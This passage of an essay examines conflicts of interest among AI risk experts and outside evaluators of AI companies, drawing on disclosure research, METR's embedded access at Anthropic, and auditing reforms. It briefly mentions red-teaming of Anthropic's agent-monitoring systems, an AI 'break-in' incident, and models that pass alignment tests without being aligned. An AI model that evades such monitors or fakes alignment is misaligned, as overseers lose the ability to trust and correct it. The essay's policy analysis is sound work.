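If each of the two teams at McMurdo had a 1 in 20 chance of detecting a large excess of chlorine that was not there, and their errors were independent, the chance that both would make the mistake was 1 in 400. But if two teams investigate an AI incident using the same company's records, and there is a 1 in 20 chance that those records are misleading, the second team adds almost no protection against that error. Scientists could measure the atmosphere over Antarctica without DuPont's permission, but the researchers who investigated OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face worked on the company's premises, with its permission.

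Part of this could be fixed by letting several outside teams test the same model, so that they could check one another much as the ozone teams did. They could also agree beforehand on what result would count as dangerous, as the rival ozone theorists in effect did when they made different predictions about chlorine monoxide. DuPont finally acted on its 1975 promise because outsiders could establish that its condition had been met. A developer's promise to pause if its models prove dangerous gives much less assurance when the developer runs the only tests.

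No test of a present model can settle whether a future one will escape human control, and no single quantity plays the role that ozone did. Forecasts of AI catastrophe are closer to the Academy's forecasts of the early 1980s, which well-informed people kept revising and which missed the largest effect. Expert panels on AI can summarise the evidence for governments, as the ozone assessments did, but they can only work with the measurements that exist. The treaty may be the more useful precedent. Its signatories agreed on modest cuts and a date to review the evidence before the forecasts had settled, then tightened the rules when new evidence showed the problem was worse.

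## Disclosure and recusal: what to declare and what declaring achieves

Disclosure lets others allow for a conflict of interest. Mack McFarland's colleagues on the Ozone Trends Panel could do this because they knew that he worked for DuPont. Ronald Fisher, however, did not tell readers of his pamphlet on smoking that tobacco manufacturers were paying him. Disclosure is the least demanding safeguard, since people only have to state their interests. Recusal, which means standing aside from a decision, is more demanding, and selling the shares that create the conflict can be more demanding still.

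People who write about AI policy do not always disclose their industry ties. In 2024, seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before committing to far-reaching rules. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that five of the seventeen held company positions that the article did not mention. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the other four had co-founded companies such as World Labs, Databricks and Together.ai. That October, the article gained a note: "Several authors have unlisted affiliations in addition to their listed university affiliation." The note did not identify the authors or the companies.

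Casper and his co-authors want governments to act sooner, so they had a reason to stress the omission, but anyone can check it. The omission doesn't refute the article, which twelve other people also signed. But a legislator is unlikely to look up seventeen careers, and might have read the article's call for caution differently knowing that it came partly from people whose companies the rules would affect.

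### What to declare

A declaration is useful if a stranger can learn from it who could reward or punish the author, and by how much. It should name the author's current and recent employers and any company the author is discussing a job with. Declared shares should include options and unvested stock, because an employee who leaves forfeits stock that has not vested, as Coxon did. Few readers need an exact figure. A range such as $500,000 to $1 million, with a note on whether this is most of the author's savings, is enough to distinguish a small holding from a large one.

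Authors should declare the amount of any grant, the grantor's name, and whether the grantor or its main donor owns shares in a company that the work affects. Otherwise a researcher at a nonprofit could appear to have no connection with Anthropic while being funded by an Anthropic investor. Authors should also declare free access to models, computing time or data, close relationships with company staff, and any agreement that limits what they may say.

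Small gifts are harder to deal with. Ciurria (2025) quotes research on hundreds of thousands of American doctors which found that even a meal worth less than $20 affected what they prescribed. This may be partly because sales staff visit doctors who already like the drug. Still, exempting small gifts means assuming they have no effect, and these data give some reason to doubt that.

Here are two declarations for the same paper. Both are invented, as are the author and the organisations.

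> **Vague (invented):** Dr Lund has advised several organisations in the AI sector and receives philanthropic support. The views in this paper are her own.

This detailed disclosure is an invented example. "Dr Lund worked for Company X, which trains frontier models, from 2022 to 2025. She owns shares in it worth $500,000 to $1 million, more than half of her savings. Her salary comes from a two-year grant of $300,000 from Foundation Y, whose main donor also owns shares in Company X. The company gave her free access to an unreleased model and read a draft, but could not change the draft. Her brother is an engineer there. A confidentiality agreement prevents her from describing two of her tests. This paper recommends compulsory outside testing, which would cost Company X money but might hurt its smaller rivals more. This statement covers January 2021 to December 2026."

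The second version takes about a minute to read. Its most unusual sentence explains how the paper's recommendation could affect the company's profits.

### RAND's statement and Open Philanthropy's rules

RAND, the think tank, published a disclosure statement with Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), *AI Security Priorities*, a paper on protecting AI systems from theft and attack. Three of the paper's twelve authors work for Irregular, a company that tests AI models for frontier developers and governments. The statement lists the recommendations that could bring Irregular business, including new auditing protocols and specifications for security tests. It also discloses that two of the three co-founded and partly own the company, and that Irregular's researchers helped design the paper's interviews and workshop. A fourth author co-founded a start-up that monitors AI agents, and the statement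 identifies the chapter that could expand the start-up's market.

The statement omits the size of each shareholding and covers only those four authors, although another works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, and another for Redwood Research, which depends on Coefficient Giving. The title page lists their employers, but readers have to work out what each might gain.

RAND also gave the statement to its peer reviewers before they began, and asked them whether the study's design could favour the authors with conflicts and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. RAND justified this by citing research that reviewers look harder at a paper when they know about its authors' conflicts. But Maderer (2019), in *Study*, describes an experiment in which disclosures made no difference to journal reviewers' recommendations or to their ratings of a paper's methods, conclusions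 and objectivity. RAND's reviewers had specific questions to answer, which may work better than just telling them about a conflict.

Grant-makers have a different problem, since their staff decide who gets money. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, published a summary of its staff rules, last dated 2025. Staff who investigated grants had to list any relatives, partners, close friends, mentors, past employers and sources of income that might overlap with the work, and update the list at least once a year. The legal team decided how to handle each serious conflict. It could have the employee tell the others who approved the grant, bring in an independent reviewer, or remove the employee from the case. Staff also had to disclose any gift worth more than $50 that they could not refuse, and needed permission before accepting outside pay.

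These are sensible rules for a field where so many people know one another. But the lists are internal, so an applicant who loses a grant to an investigator's friend may never learn how the funder handled the friendship. Staff rules also can't deal with the donors' own conflicts, such as Moskovitz and Tuna's investment in Anthropic.

### The philosophers' open letter

In July 2026, the philosophers of science Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender asked philosophy journals in an open letter to require authors to disclose conflicts of interest. O'Connor had co-written a model of how a propagandist can mislead policy makers with genuine results. According to UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026), she sees much more contact between industry and philosophy than five years ago. The letter, quoted in Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling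 for disclosures of conflicts of interest in publications* (2026), covers jobs, consultancies, grants and investments, as well as unpaid advice, free access to data or models, and close relationships with company employees.

About 170 people had signed by the time of O'Connor and Callender's *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, which argues that philosophy has almost no disclosure norms because it used to attract so little private money. One exception is the journal *Philosophy of Science*, which already requires every author to submit a declaration of competing interests, according to its *Publishing ethics*.

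Patrick Lin signed the letter but worried about the burden. He doubted he could find out who had sponsored all his conference trips over 20 years, and he pointed out that the journal *Science* asks authors to disclose even relevant personal beliefs. Callender replied that drug companies used to win doctors over with trips to places like the Bahamas. Another commenter, J. P. Loo, suggested a register of interests that each researcher would keep up to date and link to from every paper. A register would suit AI risk experts particularly well because they often publish on forums and preprint servers, where no editor asks for a declaration, and it would also cover their interviews and testimony.

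The philosopher Victor Kumar accepts the case for disclosure but thinks the letter asks for too much. In *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, on the blog Open Questions, he objects to declaring close relationships and to applying the rule to papers already in print. His objection about relationships has some merit, because a declaration about a partner or sibling exposes someone who didn't write the paper. Authors could give the details to an editor and publish only that they have a close relative at the company. Leaving relationships out would miss cases like Karnofsky's, where the marriage matters more than the salary.

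Kumar also argues that ideology distorts philosophy more than industry does. He writes that most work on AI ethics is critical of AI, partly because philosophers build careers on finding problems. Callender answered that even a small amount of biased work can do damage, as the tobacco industry's studies did.

Kumar also thinks disclosure does little when the audience shares the funder's beliefs. He compares it to telling the choir that the church pays you. Declaring a Coefficient grant to readers who admire Coefficient would likewise do little. The declaration helps a government minister from outside the field more than it helps the colleagues who review the work, so it can't replace reviewers from outside the community.

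His last worry is that declarations will become a list of people to shun. Daniel Greco, who does contract work for an AI company, also asked whether journals would eventually refuse industry-funded papers. Callender said that the letter asks only for transparency, though he favours cutting ties in special cases such as tobacco. He cited a middle course at the University of California, where researchers may take tobacco money but doing so triggers a special review.

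### What advisers do after they disclose

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether disclosure protects people who depend on biased advice. Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiment in full. Some of the 147 students estimated the value of coins in a jar that they saw for about ten seconds from three feet away. Others examined the jar closely and advised them. The estimators always earned more for being accurate. Some advisers did too, while others earned more when the estimate was too high. Half of the estimators with conflicted advisers read a bold note directly under the advice that disclosed the conflict of interest.

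The six jars held $18.16 on average. The table gives averages in dollars.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adviser's private estimate | 15.62 | 16.79 | 16.95 |
| Advice given | 16.48 | 20.16 | 24.16 |
| Estimator's answer | 14.21 | 16.81 | 18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | 5.25 | 5.14 | 6.69 |
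| Estimator's earnings per round | 1.64 | 1.59 | 1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advice by $4.00. Estimators became more sceptical, and the gap between the advice and their answers grew from $3.35 to $6.02, but this was not enough to offset the higher advice, so their answers rose by $1.33. The average answer after disclosure was almost exactly right, but only because everyone tended to underestimate the jars' value. Individual answers were further off, and the estimators earned less.

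Cain and his colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers who expect listeners to discount their advice may exaggerate it to compensate. They may also feel freer to mislead a listener who has been warned, an effect called moral licensing. The same team studied both mechanisms further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011).

Coin jars are an odd test because the estimators knew so little that ignoring bad advice could make them less accurate. A second experiment, with 261 people, used the sale prices of real houses in Pittsburgh. Each estimator had a packet of facts about every house and kept the same adviser for all four rounds, and the advisers had to write out their disclosures by hand. This time the estimators discounted conflicted advice significantly, which made their estimates more accurate, but disclosure still affected earnings in much the same way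 as before.

More explicit warnings may not help. In another of Cain's experiments, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50 per cent too high or too low. Some read that the person who suggested it wanted them to answer too high, or too low. Others read only that this person might have wanted to sway them. The suggestions pulled the students' answers towards them, and none of the warnings made a significant difference. A minister may therefore learn from a detailed declaration which way an adviser leans and still be unable to correct for it.

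Real advisers have reputations to protect, unlike anonymous students. Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reports another coin-jar experiment, this time with the advisers' reputations at stake. It found that compulsory disclosure could still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Some other experiments have found that disclosure helps, but Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that it tends to work in laboratories where it is unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Most AI risk experts with conflicts probably believe what they say, so their listeners have no deliberate lie to detect.

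AI risk experts' pay does not depend directly on the probabilities they give, so moral licensing may affect them less. It is easier to imagine them exaggerating. A company scientist who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, and expects the public to halve any figure from a company, might be tempted to say 20. Asking experts for their reasoning and a written forecast before discussing conflicts would make this harder.

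### How readers treat funded work

Disclosure can also make readers trust good research less. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent 269 American internists summaries of trials of three invented drugs, according to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012). They randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and what the summary said about its funding. The doctors could tell strong designs from weak ones, and they trusted trials more when the US National Institutes of Health had funded them, NEJM Clinician reports. But Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that the doctors marked down industry-funded trials by a similar amount whether their quality was high or low.

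The researchers found this worrying because, as Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2012) recounts, they thought a trial's credibility should depend mainly on its methods. That standard is fair to an honest company scientist who runs a large, careful trial. But the doctors' caution was also reasonable, because the funding effect appears even in drug studies whose methods look sound.

Other doctors have reacted less. A trial among general practitioners, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, found no evidence that such disclosures had a large effect on their confidence in a study's conclusions. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists rated a trial of a fictitious antipsychotic as equally reliable whether or not they read that industry had funded it, despite their critical attitude to drug companies. Those who received company money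 or visits from sales representatives found the trial more credible. A reader's own ties can therefore matter as much as the author's, so officials who choose AI advisers should also declare their own ties.

The Dutch result is also a reason to interpret polls about AI cautiously. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) found that in June 2026, 54 per cent of American adults trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some" to make decisions about AI. Only 13 per cent trusted AI companies' chief executives "a lot", and 34 per cent did not trust them at all. A poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, found that university and nonprofit researchers were among the sources people trusted for guidance on AI safety, though one in five people trusted nobody. These answers are about types of people, not particular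 warnings. Testing whether a company job makes a particular warning less credible would require an experiment that gives people the same warning and changes only who delivers it.

Declaring a tie can lower trust in an expert's sound work, but hiding it risks a greater loss if someone finds out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that disclosure lowers trust in an expert by 10 points on a 100-point scale and exposure lowers it by 40. Concealment then loses less trust on average only if the chance of exposure is below 10/40, or 25 per cent. If the chance of exposure is 5 per cent each year, the cumulative chance passes 25 per cent within six years and reaches 40 per cent after ten, so an expert with these odds does better to disclose in the long run.

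The experiments did not measure the harm caused by exposure, so the true threshold could be higher or lower. Exposure also damages colleagues who hid nothing, and an expert deciding whether to disclose may ignore that. This is a good reason for journals and panels to make disclosure compulsory, which also protects honest experts from looking worse than those who keep quiet.

### When to stand aside or sell

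Disclosure works best when the reader can check the argument and is free to reject it. It helps much less when the person with the conflict makes the decision. A grant applicant gains nothing from learning that the investigator is married to a rival applicant. The investigator should stand aside, as Open Philanthropy's rules allow, and so should an adviser with a large stake in Anthropic when a panel votes on whether to halt frontier training.

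When few people know a subject, recusal removes expertise that is hard to replace. If Maurice Seevers had withdrawn from the Surgeon General's work on addiction, the committee would have lost its only specialist. It could instead have heard his evidence, questioned him, and had somebody else draft the finding. This arrangement keeps the specialist's knowledge and removes most of his control over the finding, but it needs at least one other member able to disagree with him.

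Recusal also fails when the conflict comes up all the time. An official who works on AI policy every day and owns shares in a frontier developer would have to recuse themselves from most of the job, so selling the shares is the better remedy. Open Philanthropy's staff could not trade shares on a restricted list, but a trading ban is no substitute for selling, because it guards against insider dealing and leaves existing holdings in place. In *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, Don Moore, who ran the coin-jar experiment with Cain and Loewenstein, concludes that institutions should try to eliminate conflicts and not only disclose them.

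### Should safety staff own shares in their employer?

This problem is clearest for company safety researchers, because shares can make up much of their pay. If a researcher with $2 million in stock finds a flaw that delays a product and the share price falls by 5 per cent as a result, the researcher loses $100,000. Critics of the practice want companies to pay safety staff in cash instead. Outsiders could also verify this arrangement, since it is easier to confirm that someone owns no shares than that their shares don't affect their judgement.

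Some safety staff defend owning shares on the grounds that they can give the money away, and some expect this to do more good than refusing the shares would. They also argue that wealth makes it easier to resign. This is true of shares an employee has already sold, but unvested stock makes it harder to leave. Researchers paid only in cash still have something to fear, since they can lose their jobs by annoying the people in charge.

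Unless the company replaces safety staff's shares with cash of equal value, people who care about both safety and money will have a reason to work on making models more capable instead. Refusing shares individually has a similar drawback, because the most scrupulous people give up money while the company's incentives stay the same.

Taking shares away from safety staff also leaves the people who can overrule them with a financial interest in the decision. Each of Anthropic's founders has a stake of about $14 billion, so a 5 per cent fall in the company's value would lose each of them $700 million, or $140 million if they had already given away what they pledged. A company could start by removing the conflict from one important decision, whether a model is safe to release. It could pay the people who sign off on that decision entirely in cash and let them publish their assessment even if the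 founders disagree.

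## Making outside evaluators of AI companies independent

A company can dismiss its safety staff even if it pays them in cash, so governments and the public increasingly look to third-party evaluators to test developers' models or review their safety claims. These evaluators can still depend on the companies they evaluate. How independent they are depends on who selects them, who pays them, who grants access and can withdraw it, who controls publication, and who may later hire their staff.

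A company that controls only one of these can still influence the result. If it selects the evaluator, it can pick one whose methods rarely find problems, much as drug companies backed cardiologists who measured heartbeats instead of deaths. If it pays the evaluator, the evaluator may worry about losing the next contract. An evaluator that takes no fee still depends on the company for access, and its staff may hope for jobs there.

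Evaluators now want much deeper access than they used to have, which makes them more dependent on the companies they evaluate. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to place its own evaluators inside companies, but its point about timing is hard to dispute. Evaluators inside a company can see far more than those outside, but only with the company's permission.

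### What METR accepts and refuses

Much of the argument concerns METR, the Berkeley nonprofit that helped investigate that break-in. METR has taken no money from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. But it does use "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens are the fragments of text by which AI companies measure and bill for the use of their models.

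METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in a fundraising post that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". Several companies gave it free access to their models even when it was not running a particular evaluation. At the time, it was also willing to take donations from individual company employees, excluding senior decision-makers, as long as these made up less than half its funding. METR has since stopped taking employees' money, but it still has to hire people who might otherwise work at a frontier developer. Barnes wrote that rapidly rising pay at the companies makes this harder.

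Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, accepts donations from employees of AI companies and publishes the share of its revenue they supply. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Anthropic employees supplied 32 per cent of its revenue in 2025 and OpenAI employees 6 per cent, all as unrestricted gifts. For comparison, the international code of ethics for accountants requires extra safeguards once a single listed client has supplied more than 15 per cent of an audit firm's fees for two years running. An evaluator that gets almost a third of its income from one company's staff is not financially independent of that company in any ordinary sense, although individual donors are less likely than a company to withdraw their money all at once.

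METR's rule is stricter, but it allows money from early investors in Anthropic. Such investors finance both Schmidt Sciences, which supports METR, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, on whose recommendation METR has received money. METR would therefore refuse $1,000 from an Anthropic engineer but accept much larger sums that originally came from early shareholders. It could ask its large donors whether they still own shares and publish their answers.

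### Employee-like access to Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and on 15 October the company announced that it had begun doing so. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for a team from METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reported that their access nearly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessors and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

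Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise and independence. It defines independence as holding no equity in the company being evaluated and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR does fairly well on financial independence because it takes no cash from Anthropic. Its operational independence is more doubtful, since the METR team works in Anthropic's offices, on Anthropic's equipment, and partly with free tokens from Anthropic.

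AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators, had already proposed stricter conditions in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. It asks frontier developers not to own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. It also asks companies to bring in several evaluators and let them explain where they disagree. Anthropic is working with METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Accenture, as a large consulting firm, would need to show how much other business it does with Anthropic. Hugging Face is in some ways a rival, so it has little reason to flatter Anthropic.

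METR's largest study of Anthropic so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gives some idea of how useful this kind of access is. It examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. This estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. The study is also an imperfect test of the new terms, because nine of its eleven weeks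 fell before the October announcement.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to say which of them depended on redacted material. Readers can therefore tell which conclusions rest on evidence they cannot check.

Anthropic had more formal control over an earlier review but used it less. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. But they had worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, so they had less confidential information to reveal. Evaluators who see more will have more to leave out, and the public needs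 to know who decides what they omit.

### SE Gyges's case against METR

Before Anthropic announced the terms, the newsletter writer SE Gyges rejected the plan in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), on the grounds that METR is too close to the company, too small, and too easy to remove.

METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It also works from Constellation, a shared centre in Berkeley that houses some company staff. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. American rules for auditors single out spouses, partners and close relatives, and also apply a general test of whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would think the auditor capable of impartial judgement. Ordinary friendships would probably pass this test, but a whole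 organisation that shares offices and friends with those it evaluates might not. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. This would be cheap, and it would replace a general statement about some staff with findings about the people who assess Anthropic.

Gyges points out that a gift of tokens worth millions of dollars is valuable, because tokens are the main product AI companies sell. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had financed, and suspects that Coefficient meant the money for METR, but admits that this can't be proved. The token argument is stronger. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, according to its *Updates*, so it could probably pay for a good share of its tokens, but it could not buy access to unreleased models.

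A small team of evaluators can learn a lot about an AI company from a sample of its work, if the team chooses the sample itself. Financial auditors also take samples rather than read every invoice. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. METR told the press that it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and Gyges concludes that METR could not even record what Anthropic does, let alone check it. An evaluator doesn't need to do that much, but the size of its team matters more if Anthropic chooses what METR sees.

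The remaining objection may be the most serious, though Gyges treats it as the least important. Anthropic invited METR in and can ask it to leave, whereas a bank cannot expel its regulator. METR could announce that it had lost access, which would embarrass a company that has made such a public promise. The threat of embarrassment gives Anthropic some reason to keep METR in ordinary times, but it would be a weaker deterrent if METR were about to report that a model earning billions of dollars was unsafe.

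METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are some evidence of its independence. In a May 2026 review, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also published an updated review reflecting changes it expected Anthropic to make, but told readers to consult the original. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its early warning threshold.

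Access to private documents also let METR catch a difference in wording that outsiders could not have noticed. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in its private report and acknowledged that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

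A friendly evaluator's criticism deserves more weight than its praise because the evaluator has something to lose by criticising. These examples make it hard to argue that METR simply approves whatever Anthropic writes. But in both of its reviews of automated research, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, so Anthropic could accept the criticism without giving up a product. Nobody has yet seen what either organisation would do if METR concluded that Anthropic should stop.

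### Job offers and rival investors

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), who has also studied technology companies' influence on academic research, finds gaps in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's own standard for independent evaluations. The standard covers jobs that evaluators hold at the company or a direct competitor while working on the evaluation, but not a job they left last month or hope to start next month.

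Bak-Coleman reports, citing METR's own disclosures, that one of the people who assessed Anthropic for METR was in talks about a job at Anthropic. METR could still truthfully answer "no" to the question about simultaneous employment. Since METR disclosed the talks, the problem is a weak standard rather than concealment. Accountants' rules require an auditor who is discussing a job with a client to report it and leave that audit. METR had six people on the team, so it could have done the same, though the work would have taken longer.

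Past employment calls for a longer window. The journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Under that rule, Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team for METR in September 2026, would have to declare his old job until September 2030. Barring him from all evaluation until then would waste what he knows. He could instead assess OpenAI or Google DeepMind and leave Anthropic to colleagues, provided he also declares any Anthropic shares, whose value might rise if a rival did badly.

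AEF-1 only partly addresses conflicts of interest involving competitors, because it requires an evaluator to disclose a competitor's stake but does not clearly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator. In November, OpenAI chose Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, as one of four embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to press reports cited in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), but Goodfire turned the idea down. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not treat it as an independent check.

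OpenAI's terms for Apollo are more useful as a model. Six Apollo staff will work at the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence behind their conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something it cannot establish independently, Apollo may publish it only with a formal attestation from OpenAI. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal. That puts some pressure on the company to stand behind its staff's statements, but the attestation requirement also means that a worried employee's account may never reach the public.

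Having multiple evaluators protects the public less if they share people. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) notes that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and former chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser at Transluce. Both organizations are among OpenAI's four assessors. If they agree about a model, a minister should give their agreement more weight than a single assessment but probably less than two independent ones.

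### A proposal to audit frontier developers

In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and many colleagues outlined a possible, more formal system in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They define an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, with deep access to private information. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, its protection against theft, and how it makes decisions about safety. The co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who would gain work and influence from such a system.

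The "AI Assurance Levels" proposed by Brundage and colleagues indicate how much confidence an audit can support. Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, auditors see more private information, depend less on the company's word, and look at risks across the organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. METR's work at Anthropic looks like a move from level 1 towards level 2. A label of this kind would help a legislator who hears that outsiders have "evaluated" a model but doesn't know how thoroughly.

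To protect auditors' independence, the proposal would require disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and audit firms. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, which can do a lot of damage even when every auditor is honest. If each auditor independently has a 30 per cent chance of mistakenly passing a dangerous model, a company that quietly tries four auditors and publishes the best result has a 76 per cent chance of obtaining a pass (1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup>). Requiring companies to announce each audit before it begins would largely prevent this.

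Disclosure does not settle how much money is too much. Anthropic's ban on evaluators who hold its equity sets a clear limit for shares. For revenue, the Forum's letter refers to "significant" business, which an evaluator and its critics could interpret differently. A fixed limit like the accountants' 15 per cent would be arbitrary but easy to check. It should include donations from a company's staff, and free tokens valued at their market price. Brundage and colleagues also want new ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

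Some evaluators doubt that anyone can yet audit AI in the accountant's sense. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) that the science of losing control of AI is too immature for talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies rarely make claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and a model may have learned to do well on alignment tests without being aligned. METR also said, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that nobody should regard its early pilot work as an audit of GPT-4 or Claude. Cotra's objection is a good reason to publish as much evidence as possible, so that other researchers can argue about it. Independence still matters, because loose standards leave more room for an evaluator's sympathies to affect the verdict.

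### What accountants changed after Enron

When the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had recently earned $25 million in one year for auditing it and $27 million for other services. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which stopped auditors from selling their audit clients services such as bookkeeping. The Act also moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors. The partner who leads an audit must hand it over after five years. A firm may not audit a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for the firm within the previous year.

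Congress also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms and punish bad work. Only two of its five members may be accountants, and listed companies fund it through a compulsory fee. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI that could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation.

The Act did not stop companies from paying their own auditors, so in this respect METR is more independent than any large accounting firm. But the law requires listed companies to have an audit, and a company that dismisses its auditor must tell investors and report any recent disagreements with the auditor. Frontier developers could voluntarily adopt the same disclosure rule. If Anthropic promised to explain publicly why it had ended an evaluator's access, and to let the evaluator reply, it would be harder for Anthropic to quietly remove METR over an unwelcome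 finding.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies stop choosing and paying their auditors comes from a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published the results in 2013. The state required heavily polluting plants to have yearly environmental audits, and each plant hired its own auditor. An auditor who reported illegal pollution could expect to lose that plant's business.

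The experiment covered 473 plants. About half hired auditors as before. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians revisited a random sample of these plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke. The true figure was 59 per cent. Auditors working under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The auditors who worked under both systems reported honestly under the new rules but kept understating pollution under the old ones, so the difference came from their incentives rather than their characters. Plants audited under the new rules also cut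 their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. A rough calculation suggests that the changes reinforce one another. If an auditor's next contract with a company is worth $1 million, and a clean report raises the chance of getting it from 50 to 90 per cent, a false clean report is worth $400,000 to the auditor. If technicians re-check one audit in ten and always detect a false one, the penalty must exceed $4 million to deter lying, which a small firm may be unable to pay. If a lottery decides who gets the next contract, a clean report no longer affects the auditor's chances, and a modest penalty is enough unless the company offers a bribe or a job.

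### What it would take to copy this for AI

The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with the older systems.

| | Gujarat before the reform | Gujarat experiment | US listed companies since 2002 | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects? | The plant | A lottery | Independent directors | Anthropic |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central pool | The company | METR's donors |
| Who re-checks? | Nobody routinely | Independent technicians | The oversight board | Nobody routinely |

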